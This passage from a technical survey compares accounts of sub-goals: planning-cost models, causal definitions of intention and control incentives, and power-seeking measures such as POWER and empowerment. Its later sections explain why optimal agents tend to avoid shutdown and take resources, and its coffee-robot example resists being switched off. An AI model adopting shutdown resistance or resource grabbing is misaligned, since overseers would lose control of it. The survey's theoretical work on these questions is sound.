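A sub-goal helps breadth-first search when the number of states grows quickly with distance. In an open grid, the number of squares within a distance d grows roughly as d², so two searches of half the distance together cover about half as many squares. In one such grid, *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* reports 49 squares visited without a sub-goal and 26 with the best one. In the two-room graph, which is more like a corridor, a search from L1 finds only one or two new states at each distance, so stopping the first search early saves little and the second search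 repeats some of the work. The same paper reports that no sub-goal was useful for breadth-first search on a ten-state graph, even though it had an obvious bottleneck.

Iterative-deepening search gives a different answer. It follows one path at a time up to a limit of one move, then starts again with a limit of two moves, and so on until it finds the target. If each state it steps onto counts as one step, including the start of each pass, the average counts from L1 to R1 are:

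| Search algorithm | Straight to R1 | By way of D |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Iterative-deepening | 25 | 15.5 |
| Random walk | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The sub-goal helps iterative deepening because the algorithm repeats all its shallower searches every time it raises the depth limit, so one deep search takes much more computation than two shallow ones.

A sub-goal can never help a random walk. If H(s,z) is the average number of moves a random walk takes to get from s to z, then

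H(s,z) + H(z,g) ≥ H(s,g)

with equality only if every path from s to g passes through z. D does no harm in the table because the walk has to cross it anyway. In an open grid it doesn't have to cross the midpoint, so a sub-goal there adds moves. Correa and colleagues have to force their random-walk planner to use a sub-goal in order to compare one sub-goal with another.

Over all 42 tasks, iterative deepening takes 10.8 steps on average. With the doorway D as the only sub-goal, the average falls to 7.7. With either mouth it falls to 9, and with an inner state it stays at 10.8. Breadth-first search averages 4.5 steps, and no single sub-goal reduces the number of steps for any task. Whether the doorway is a useful sub-goal therefore depends on how the agent searches.

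The results also depend on how search effort is counted. The 2020 paper describes the effort of breadth-first search as proportional to the number of states closer to the start than the target is. By that rule, going from L1 to R1 still takes more effort through D (6 instead of 5), but going from LM to RM takes less (2 instead of 4), and D becomes the best single sub-goal for the 42 tasks. A sub-goal would also reduce search effort on the ten-state graph, so the paper's program probably counted more than its text describes.

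The best sub-goals also depend on what the agent knows. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* looked for the best three sub-goals in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. For breadth-first search, they were a bottleneck and two states close to it. For a search guided by an estimate of each state's distance from the target, they were three bottlenecks spread across the puzzle, because the estimate made the long stretches between them easy to plan.

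### Paying for the choice itself

The middle equation does not count the computation the agent uses to compare sub-goals. If all seven states are sub-goals, the iterative-deepening count from L1 to R1 falls to 11, because each search only has to find a neighbouring state. But the agent still has to choose the right chain of neighbours, which is the original planning problem, and the equation leaves that computation out. The simulations limit this by fixing the number of sub-goals in advance.

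*Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) proposes an objective for choosing options. The objective favors options that let an agent earn a high return by combining only a few of them, and it favors having fewer options to choose from at each decision. In a version of the four-room grid, the resulting options seemed to lead to the entrances of rooms, though the algorithm had no rule for finding entrances.

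Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, measure planning time by the number of sweeps that value iteration needs. They look for the fewest options that let it finish within a given number of sweeps, or the fewest sweeps possible with a given number of options. Each option has one starting state and one end state. On the two-room graph with R1 as the goal, an option from the doorway D to R1 cuts the number of sweeps from four to three. The best single option runs from LM, the mouth of the far room, to R1. It cuts the number to two, because L1 and L2 can then take their values directly from LM.

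Finding the best options is hard in general. Each option brings some states to their correct values within the time allowed, and the task is to choose the fewest options that together cover every state. Jinnai and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as set cover, a standard problem with no known algorithm that is fast in every case. When each action has a predictable outcome, their approximate method returns a set at most about log n times larger than the smallest possible, where n is the size of the problem. No fast method can do fundamentally better unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When outcomes involve chance, no fast method can guarantee a much better result than returning every candidate option, under a similar assumption.

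Adding the best option one at a time doesn't work either. In a six-state example from the paper, the best single option starts at the fifth state, but the best pair starts at the second and the fourth. A state can therefore be the best sub-goal on its own but not belong to the best set, and you can't detect this by scoring each state separately.

On an 11-by-11 grid of four rooms, Jinnai and colleagues found the best sets of up to four options by trying every possibility. These options started close to the bottlenecks, and small sets chosen by betweenness did nearly as well. This is good evidence that bottlenecks can help a planner, but the paper doesn't count the work of learning what each option does.

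### Short descriptions and hidden clusters

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, also ask which sub-goals an ideal agent would have, but their answer does not involve a search algorithm. They divide the map into regions and give the agent a skill for leaving each region by each of its exits. The best division is the one that gives the shortest description of optimal behaviour across all the agent's tasks. Its length in bits is

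Σ log₂ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of choices open to the agent at the i-th decision that earlier ones have not already settled. When the agent is choosing for the task as a whole, these include the skills as well as the single moves. Inside a skill, they include only the single moves. Once the agent has settled how to leave a room, every later task can reuse the skill at no further cost, so a skill pays if enough tasks share it.

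Solway and colleagues prove that the same division minimises the typical number of attempts (the geometric mean) an agent needs to discover the right behaviour by trial and error. In their simulation of a grid of rooms, an agent with skills for reaching doorways learned faster than one without skills, but an agent with skills for reaching corners learned more slowly.

Describing the 42 shortest paths on the two-room graph takes about 118 bits with single moves alone. Splitting the graph between D and RM, with one skill for leaving each half, raises this to about 126 bits. In rooms this small, the extra option at each starting point adds more bits than the skills save. For much the same reason, D gives no net saving with breadth-first search.

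In larger grids, the shortest description usually splits the map at the doorways. When several paths were equally short, the best split could depend on which ones the researchers used, and it sometimes isolated a single state near the middle of a room. Solway and colleagues note that van Dijk's goal-information measure picks out similar places. They treated these states as a nuisance and selected paths so that the traffic along each edge matched that edge's betweenness. This was a reasonable way to break ties, but it may also have made agreement with bottleneck measures more likely.

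Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, assume that the environment contains hidden clusters and that the agent infers them from experience. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | G) ∝ P(G | H) P(H)

where G is the graph the agent has observed and H is a division into clusters, with a simpler map of how the clusters connect. A division is more probable if it has many connections within clusters and few between them. The agent plans a route on the simpler map, then works out only the steps to the next cluster. With a billion states and nine levels of clusters, Tomov and colleagues estimate that finding the first few moves takes about 19 units of time and memory, compared with a billion for an ordinary search. The saving has a price, since the simpler map leaves out some connections and the agent may miss a shortcut.

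The computation that planning requires motivates this account but does not appear in its formula, so the account can give a different answer from Correa and colleagues' model. Tomov and colleagues' model also takes the agent's tasks into account, and it favours clusters that contain both the start and the goal. Frequent journeys from LM to RM are therefore a reason to put both mouths in one cluster, with no boundary at the doorway. For Correa and colleagues' agent with iterative deepening, the same journeys make the doorway more valuable as a sub-goal.

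### Whether finding sub-goals costs more than it saves

An agent might care about memory use as well as run-time. Breadth-first search is fast because it stores every state it has visited, while iterative deepening takes longer but stores only its current path. A person with little working memory might reasonably use the slower method, and would then find the doorway useful as a sub-goal, while a computer with plenty of memory would not. Correa and colleagues leave memory out of their equations but say that the framework could include it.

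A more serious problem, as with options, is the computation needed to find the best sub-goals. Correa and colleagues accept that a brute-force search for them takes more computation than solving the task directly, and Jinnai and colleagues say the same of their approximate methods. On the two-room graph, running iterative deepening once for each of the 42 tasks takes about 453 steps. D then saves about 3 steps per task, so the agent would need nearly 150 further tasks to make up for the search. By then it would also have found a route for every task, and if it could remember those routes, it would no longer need to plan.

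Correa and colleagues reply that an agent can approximate the best sub-goals without computing them. Over the 11,117 small graphs they studied, betweenness came close to the scores for iterative deepening. An agent can estimate betweenness by remembering which states it often passes through on good routes. For a random walk, a state's number of neighbours is a good guide to how useful it is as a sub-goal, and takes almost no work to find. An agent can also learn from one task which sub-goals are likely to help with others.

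In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) provide some evidence that learning can do this. They trained neural networks to predict shortest paths on graphs of 8 and 15 states. Where several paths were equally short, the networks tended to choose those through states with high betweenness, even though the training examples included all the paths equally often. A version that received a list of each graph's connections did the same on graphs it had never seen. Networks trained on random walks did not develop this preference, so it seems to come from learning efficient routes.

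The effect was small, and the networks learned from shortest paths that a conventional program had already worked out. Training on the 8-state graphs took about 30,000 updates with 128 examples each. Li and McClelland describe the computation needed to choose sub-goals as spread over the history of learning, but an agent that faces a single unfamiliar task has no such history.

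## Sub-goals as outcomes for whose sake an agent acts

Even when planning takes no effort, an agent has a reason to go through the doorway on its way to R1, and the causal account defines a sub-goal by that reason. For example, suppose a robot raises dust every time it crosses a kitchen to fetch coffee beans. Each trip produces both outcomes, but the robot makes the trip only for the sake of the beans.

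Ward and colleagues separate the two kinds of outcome by asking what the agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed regardless of what it does. The robot could stay where it is if the beans were certain to arrive, but it would still have to go if only the dust were certain to rise.

### Structural causal influence models

These questions are about choices the agent did not make, so answering them requires a model of cause and effect. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) is a graph of variables in which each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect. The agent sets the decision variables and tries to maximise the sum of the utility variables. Chance variables represent everything else. Each chance or utility variable is a function of its direct causes and a random outside factor.

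No function determines a decision until the agent adopts a policy, which specifies a decision for everything the agent might observe. A setting assigns a value to every outside factor. Together, the policy and the setting determine everything else.

In a small model, the coffee robot chooses between fetching the beans and staying put. Coffee adds 1 to its utility, and the trip subtracts 0.2.

```
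decision ---> beans ---> coffee ---> utility
   |                                    ^
   |---> dust                           |
   |                                    |
   +-------- cost of the trip ----------+
```

Fetching the beans yields a utility of 0.8, and staying put yields 0. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a chosen value and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, an intervention can make the beans arrive even though the robot stayed put. The robot then gets its coffee without the trip, which yields a utility of 1.

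### Instrumental control incentives

One sign that a variable matters to an agent is that the agent would do better if it could choose the variable's value. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call this the value of control and show that it is too broad a criterion, because it includes variables the agent cannot influence. In their example, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. It would benefit from choosing the opinions the user held beforehand, but no post can change those. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had found a similar fault in an earlier definition of incentives, which included events the agent could not bring about.

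An instrumental control incentive is limited to what the decision can affect. Let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take if the agent chose d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is a decision d for which

E_π\*[U_X(d)] ≠ E_π\*[U]

Here U is total utility, and U_X(d) is the total utility when X takes the value X(d) but the agent still acts on π\*. Both sides are averages given what the agent observes.

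The robot's optimal policy is to fetch the beans. Suppose it made the trip but the beans were missing, as they would be if it had stayed put. Its utility would fall from 0.8 to −0.2, so it has an incentive on the beans. If it made the trip without raising dust, its utility would still be 0.8, so it has no incentive on the dust.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone determines which incentives are possible. A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision to a utility variable that passes through X. The test is sound, because without such a path there can be no incentive. It is also complete, because for any graph with such a path, some choice of functions produces an incentive, though not every choice does. For example, if a pot of coffee were always on the table, the graph could still have a path through the beans,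 but the beans would make no difference.

The test can help a designer remove an incentive. In the example with the posts, a path runs from the algorithm's choice through the user's changed opinions to clicks, so the algorithm may gain by changing what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that model predicts. Changed opinions then have no path to the reward. In practice, this works only if the predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts on the user.

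*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to each action of an agent trained on immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, but this agent has one only on the next state, its immediate reward and the approval. At L1 on the two-room graph, it would have a control incentive on reaching LM but not on reaching the doorway, though the overseer might approve of LM because it leads to the doorway.

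Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. Drawing it also requires knowing the causal relationships beforehand, and such diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

### From one guaranteed outcome to a formal definition

An incentive describes what an optimal agent could gain or lose through a variable. Ward and colleagues instead want to explain why an agent follows the policy it actually does, and they define intention in three steps.

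In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action at least as good. If the beans were guaranteed, staying put would yield 1, compared with 0.8 for the trip, so the robot intends to get the beans. If only the dust were guaranteed, staying put would yield 0, so the robot does not intend to raise dust. By the same test, the dentist who cannot avoid causing pain does not intend it, because leaving the tooth in would be no better if the pain were guaranteed.

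This version fails when an agent has several reasons. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 6, for a net gain of 6. If any one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still give and would appear to intend none of them. If any two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, so she would keep it.

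The second version therefore allows an outcome to belong to a larger set that passes the test, as long as no smaller part of the set passes. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives but does not care about, belongs to no such set, because any set that passes with the newsletter would also pass without it.

The third version accounts for luck. Suppose that on half of all mornings a delivery brings beans whatever the robot does, and the robot cannot tell in advance which mornings those are. Fetching yields 0.8, and staying put yields 0.5 on average. If the beans were guaranteed on mornings without a delivery, staying put would yield 1. Guaranteeing them only on delivery mornings would leave it at 0.5. The robot therefore intends to get the beans only on mornings when no delivery comes.

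In the full definition, an agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome's variable belongs to a set Y, and there is an alternative policy π̂, such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_Y(π|W)]

On the right side of the inequality, the agent follows π̂. W lists settings for each variable in Y, and only in those settings does the variable take the value it would have had under π. The list for the outcome's variable must include the setting in question. The inequality must fail if you remove any variable from Y or any setting from W.

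The same formula applies to plans with several steps. The robot in Ward and colleagues' example also has to operate an espresso machine. If that subtracts 0.1, making coffee yields 0.7. Guaranteeing only the beans or only the machine's operation does not make staying put worthwhile, because coffee requires both. Staying put with both guaranteed yields 1, which is more than 0.7, so the robot intends both. The robot also resists being switched off before the coffee is ready, which is intended under the definition for the same reason.

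### The doorway and the key

This account does not require a range of possible goals. With γ = 0.9 as before, an agent at L1 whose only goal is R1 gets 0.729 by taking the shortest path. The choice of a whole policy can count as a single decision, with the agent's positions after each move as the chance variables.

An alternative policy goes back and forth between L1 and L2, but would head for R1 from anywhere else. This policy earns nothing by itself, but if something placed the agent at the doorway after its second move, the same policy would reach R1 on the fourth move and yield 0.729. Being at the doorway is therefore an intended outcome. Being at LM after the first move and being at RM after the third are also intended outcomes, so the definition does not rank the three.

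It also identifies the key at L2, which the information measures missed when the doorway was locked. Going through L2 takes five moves and yields 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Going straight to the doorway yields nothing without the key but 0.729 if the key is guaranteed, so the agent intends to get the key.

As with weighted betweenness, the doorway is not a sub-goal if all the agent's goals are in the left room, because guaranteeing that the agent reached the doorway would not help it.

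### Beliefs and causes

Ward and colleagues normally take the SCIM to represent the agent's beliefs. The woman who mistakes petrol for gin therefore intends to mix the petrol with the tonic, because in her model the mixture is the drink she wants. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle are different people.

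Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They also prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome's variable to its utility. If a graph has such a path, some choice of functions makes the agent intend an outcome of that variable. They prove this by choosing functions so that utility depends only on the variable, which in turn depends only on the decision.

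These results matter partly because an earlier definition of intention lacked the link to causes. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in two stages. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a minimal set of variables such that, if their values were guaranteed, some alternative action would be at least as good as the one chosen. The agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable and that value is the best of those it considers possible.

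The second stage of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can misidentify what an agent intends. Suppose a video recommender earns reward for viewing time, and the best outcome for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. The definition implies that the recommender intends the sleeping user's viewing, because that outcome is the best, and does not intend the viewing that its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues avoid both mistakes by dropping the requirement that the outcome be the best and asking in which settings the outcome gave the agent a reason for its policy.

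### Incentive without intention

The two concepts are not equivalent, even though they share a graphical test. If the robot's trip also switches on a hall light, worth 0.1, and leaves muddy tracks, worth −0.05, the trip now yields 0.85.

| Effect of the trip | Trip without this effect | Staying put with this effect guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Beans arrive | −0.15 | 1 |
| Hall light comes on | 0.75 | 0.1 |
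| Robot leaves muddy tracks | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Dust rises | 0.85 | 0 |

The robot has an incentive on every variable for which the middle column differs from 0.85, including the light and the mud. The mud counts because Everitt and colleagues' definition uses "≠", so it covers harmful effects as well as useful ones. Only the beans, and the coffee they lead to, would make staying put at least as good as the trip, so the robot intends only those. The robot benefits from the light but would have made the trip without it.

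Incentives and intentions can also differ because an incentive attaches to a variable and an intention to one of its values. When a robotic surgeon performs a risky operation, it has an incentive on the variable for whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because even if the patient were guaranteed to die without surgery, withholding surgery would not be as good as operating.

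Intention is closer to the ordinary idea of a sub-goal, but it does not separate sub-goals from final goals, since the robot intends both the beans and the coffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that in some environments, an assistant that mistakes a person's means for her ends produces very bad outcomes. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste or may only want to be healthy. A modeller who knows the utility function can use a SCIM to distinguish means from ends, because the coffee affects utility directly, while the beans affect it only through the coffee. Some outcomes are both sub-goals and final goals, such as good grades that a student enjoys and also needs for a job.

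### Choosing variables and alternatives

An agent's intentions depend on how finely the model divides events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intends the collision but not the death, because guaranteeing the death alone would not stop the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death.

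The student's grades raise a related problem. Suppose good grades and a job are worth 10 each, studying is worth −1, and good grades lead to the job. Studying then yields 19. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would yield 10, so the student would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would yield 20. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to change the student's choice, so any set that adds the job is larger than necessary, and the definition wrongly implies that the student does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a separate variable for the student's pleasure in good grades. Guaranteeing both the pleasure and the job then changes the choice, while guaranteeing only one of them does not. Ward and colleagues keep the requirement that the set be as small as possible, so their definition gives the same wrong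 answer without the extra variable.

One response is to accept that intention depends on how the situation is described. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* treats what counts as an agent's intention as "up for negotiation", even after the modeller has drawn a causal diagram. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) builds a similar dependence into a logic, in which the problem an agent is trying to solve limits what it can intend. In the trolley case, this suggests choosing variables that match the distinctions the person was considering.

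What an agent intends also depends on the alternative policies. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases, a man takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend. The pay is worth 5 to him, impressing her is worth 3, and the work itself is worth -1, so the job is worth 7. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But suppose the alternative is a job with the same pay that would please his parents, which is worth 2. That job would be worth 9, more than the job he took, if his girlfriend were guaranteed to be impressed. He therefore intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

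The choice of alternative policies affects the two-room graph too. If the only alternative turns back whenever it is at LM, D or RM, placing the agent at the doorway achieves nothing, and the agent's only intended outcome is arriving at R1. The doorway qualifies as a sub-goal only if the alternatives include a policy that would continue from there to R1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the default action, which is often doing nothing, together with what society expects or considers right. Those alternatives suit questions of blame, but for sub-goals it seems better to include policies that skip one step and carry out the rest.

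### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner borrow a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy would have shattered it instead. Her throw is still an actual cause under their definition, which lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. If neither had thrown, the bottle would have survived.

Suppose the broken bottle is worth 1 to Suzy, throwing costs her 0.05, and Billy would miss one time in ten. Throwing has an expected value of 0.95, and waiting for Billy has an expected value of 0.9. If the bottle were guaranteed to break in the cases where Billy would miss, the value of waiting would rise to 1. By Ward and colleagues' definition, she therefore intentionally breaks the bottle only in those cases. In the other nine out of ten, she makes the same throw with the same beliefs and desires,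 but does not intentionally break it. This is awkward for an account of her reasons, because she cannot tell the cases apart when she throws. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to affect a variable works better here, because it applies to all the cases together and implies that she intends to affect the bottle.

Ward and colleagues also conclude that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that every policy would produce. That does not follow from their definition. Suppose that if the robot stays put, a hired helper brings the beans for a fee of 0.5. The beans arrive either way, and the robot gets 0.8 by fetching them and 0.5 by staying put. Now test staying put with different guarantees:

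| Guaranteed while the robot stays put | Utility |
|---|---|
| The beans arrive | 0.5 |
| The helper does not come | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Only the pair reaches 0.8, so the beans belong to a smallest set that passes, and the robot intends to get them. The paper's proof fails at the step that compares the outcome under two policies without holding anything else fixed. The theorem about actual causes still holds, because actual causation lets us hold the helper's absence fixed, as it did with Billy's.

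Neither answer is clearly right. The robot went to the shelf to save the fee, which suggests that the beans were not its reason. But it wanted beans without a fee, and fetching them gave it that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar verdict on a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith, although Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. They hold that if Jones is certain of this, he intends to kill Smith but deserves no blame for the death.

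### Degrees of intention

The definition gives a yes or no, and a small change in value can reverse the answer. In the version with the mud, the trip's downsides total 0.25. The robot does not intend to switch on the hall light if the light is worth 0.25, but does if it is worth 0.26. The threshold makes sense because above it, the light alone would justify the trip. But the definition treats a light worth 0.26 the same as coffee worth 1.

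Existing graded measures can show how reliably an agent produces an outcome that someone has already identified as its aim, but they do not identify the aim. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines an "intention-quotient", which scores how close an agent's policy is to the best policy for reaching a chosen set of states. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses the probability that an agent will fulfil a given desire from its current state. On either measure alone, a robot that always raises dust would score as well for raising dust as for fetching beans.

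One could turn the causal definition into a measure of degree by recording how much a guarantee improves the alternative. Guaranteeing the beans raises the value of staying put by 1, while guaranteeing a light worth 0.26 raises it by 0.26. For sets such as Alice's reasons, one would also have to divide the improvement among the members, and the definition has no rule for that.

### Several decisions and agents without a model

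Ward and colleagues define intention only for a single decision. Their definition can cover an agent in an MDP if the whole policy is treated as one decision, but it then does not show what the agent intended by one particular move. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to models with several agents and decisions, testing one decision at a time against a set of alternatives. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) examines SCIMs with several decisions, but does not extend the definition of intention to them. It also examines when one decision relies on another, meaning that a change in the policy for the second can make a previously optimal rule for the first no longer optimal. If fetching the beans is worthwhile only when the robot will later run the machine, the first decision relies on the second.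 A definition of intention for several decisions would have to settle whether the later decision may change when the test guarantees that the robot gets the beans.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to an algorithm's design rather than to the agent, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The two tests can give different results, because a designer may add a part for the sake of an outcome that the finished system has no reason to pursue.

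Some agents may have no causal model. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns which actions earn reward without learning what those actions bring about. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent can still have intent in a legal sense, which requires only that it wants an outcome, believes its action might bring the outcome about, and acts because of that belief. The paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word here. Under Ward and colleagues' subjective definition, a model-free robot that has learned to go to the shelf cannot intend to get beans, because its own model has no variable for them. Their behavioural version of the definition builds on the idea that an observer can supply the causal model instead and check whether the robot stops making the trip when the beans are already there.

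## States that are useful for many different goals

A coffee robot has little use for beans except to make coffee, but a charged battery would help it with almost any job. You can therefore judge that charging the battery is worthwhile without knowing the robot's goal. Several researchers have turned this idea into measures that score a state by how useful it is across many final goals.

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this idea, known as instrumental convergence, some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it is much harder to show that agents will pursue these things than to show that the things would be useful. He gives his own case as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not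 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

A score averaged over goals measures a state's instrumental worth, or how good a sub-goal the state would be for an agent whose final goal you don't know. It doesn't show whether a particular agent has the state as a sub-goal, because that depends on the agent's own goal, as control incentives and intentions do. The doorway, D, is useful for many tasks on the two-room graph, but an agent at L1 that wants to reach L2 has no reason to go to D.

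### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s,γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*_R(s,γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and E is an average over a distribution of reward functions. V\*_R(s,γ) is the value of s if the agent acts optimally for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction in front converts the discounted sum into an amount per step, because the sum could grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

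Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in its current state for good or move to one other state and stay there, the current state's POWER for a patient agent is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

To calculate POWER on the two-room graph, let the agent stay put as well as move. Suppose it earns 1 for every step it spends in a target state, which is equally likely to be any of the seven. A target d steps away then contributes γ^(d−1), and the agent's present state contributes 1. POWER is the average of the seven contributions:

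| State | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| LM, RM | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| L1, L2, R1, R2 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

An agent with γ below 0.5 does best at a mouth, which has three neighbours, while D has only two. When γ is above 0.5, D is the best state because every other state is within two steps of it.

The scores converge as γ approaches 1, since a patient agent can eventually reach any state. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where all rewards lie between b and c. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1. POWER is therefore better at identifying choices that the agent can't undo than at ranking states it can easily move between.

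### Why most reward functions favour more choices

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. One leads to room A, and the other lets the agent choose between rooms B and C. The agent will stay in its room permanently, and it is patient enough to care only about the reward there. If the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, A is the best room in two of the six possible orders, and B or C is the best in the other four.

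The proof by Turner and colleagues generalises this count. Swapping the rewards of A and B in any reward function that favours A produces one that favours the other branch. Each function that favours A has a partner that doesn't, so A can't be favoured more than half the time. "Most" here means that, of all the ways to reassign a reward function's values among the states, at least as many favour one alternative as favour the other. This holds for every starting reward function and for every distribution over reward functions.

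The theorem applies to optimal policies in MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and has further conditions:

- **For states:** s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions if the patterns of visits available from s include a copy of those available from s′. A copy means that swapping some states in pairs turns one set of patterns into part of the other. Patterns that are never uniquely best don't need a match.
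- **For actions:** the same copying condition must hold between what the agent can do after action a and after action a′. Action a then leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions if the agent cannot return to its present state after a′. It is optimal at least as often if the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions.
- **For long-run average reward:** only the states that the agent keeps visiting have to match, which makes the copying condition easier to meet. The patterns under comparison must not share states with the other patterns that could be best.

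The long-run result implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, if shutdown is a state the agent can never leave and the agent could settle in other states instead. In the game Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities.

Turner and colleagues proved this for at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to three-quarters for a small environment with a shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay. It suggests that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

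These results are of little use for the two-room graph. The agent can undo every move, so the result about which action leads to more POWER never applies. The result about states can't rank D against a mouth either, because any ranking it gives must hold at every discount factor, and the order of these two changes at 0.5.

A state with more POWER also isn't always the best place to go. Turner and colleagues give an example where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because POWER is an average of how much a state is worth, and the probability is how often going there is best. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and in this example the choice of account can change which move counts as better.

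### Agents that take resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but their theorem is not about resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares included resources explicitly in a 2016 model. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the model's environment as a set of separate regions, with the agent deciding how to divide its resources among them. Rules specify how each region changes and how the resources the agent uses at one step produce new ones at the next.

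Such an agent might take resources from a place it doesn't care about. For example, suppose it wants only to have as many chairs as possible in one region, and a second region contains timber. If fetching the timber uses fewer resources than the timber provides, the agent can make more chairs by taking it, and what happens to the second region doesn't affect its goal.

This is closer to the ordinary idea of taking resources than counting reachable states is, but the conclusion depends on the rules for what resources can do. Tarsney similarly argues that each model assumes a particular kind of environment, so neither is enough on its own to show that a sub-goal is useful across a wide range of situations.

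### Empowerment

POWER needs a distribution over reward functions. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, needs no rewards at all. It is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry to its later sensor states:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and Sₙ is what it senses afterwards. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the sequences. This maximum is the Shannon capacity of a channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is its sensor readings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by Abel, Bowling and colleagues, gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one.

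Empowerment counts only outcomes that the agent can both choose and detect. At D, an agent that always moves in the direction it chooses has 1 bit of one-step empowerment. If one move in ten goes the other way, this falls to 0.53 bits. If the direction is random, empowerment is zero, although the agent may still end up on either side.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach in n steps. If the agent can tell all seven states apart and has to move at each step, the two-room graph gives these values in bits:

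| Steps | D | LM, RM | L1, L2, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 2 |
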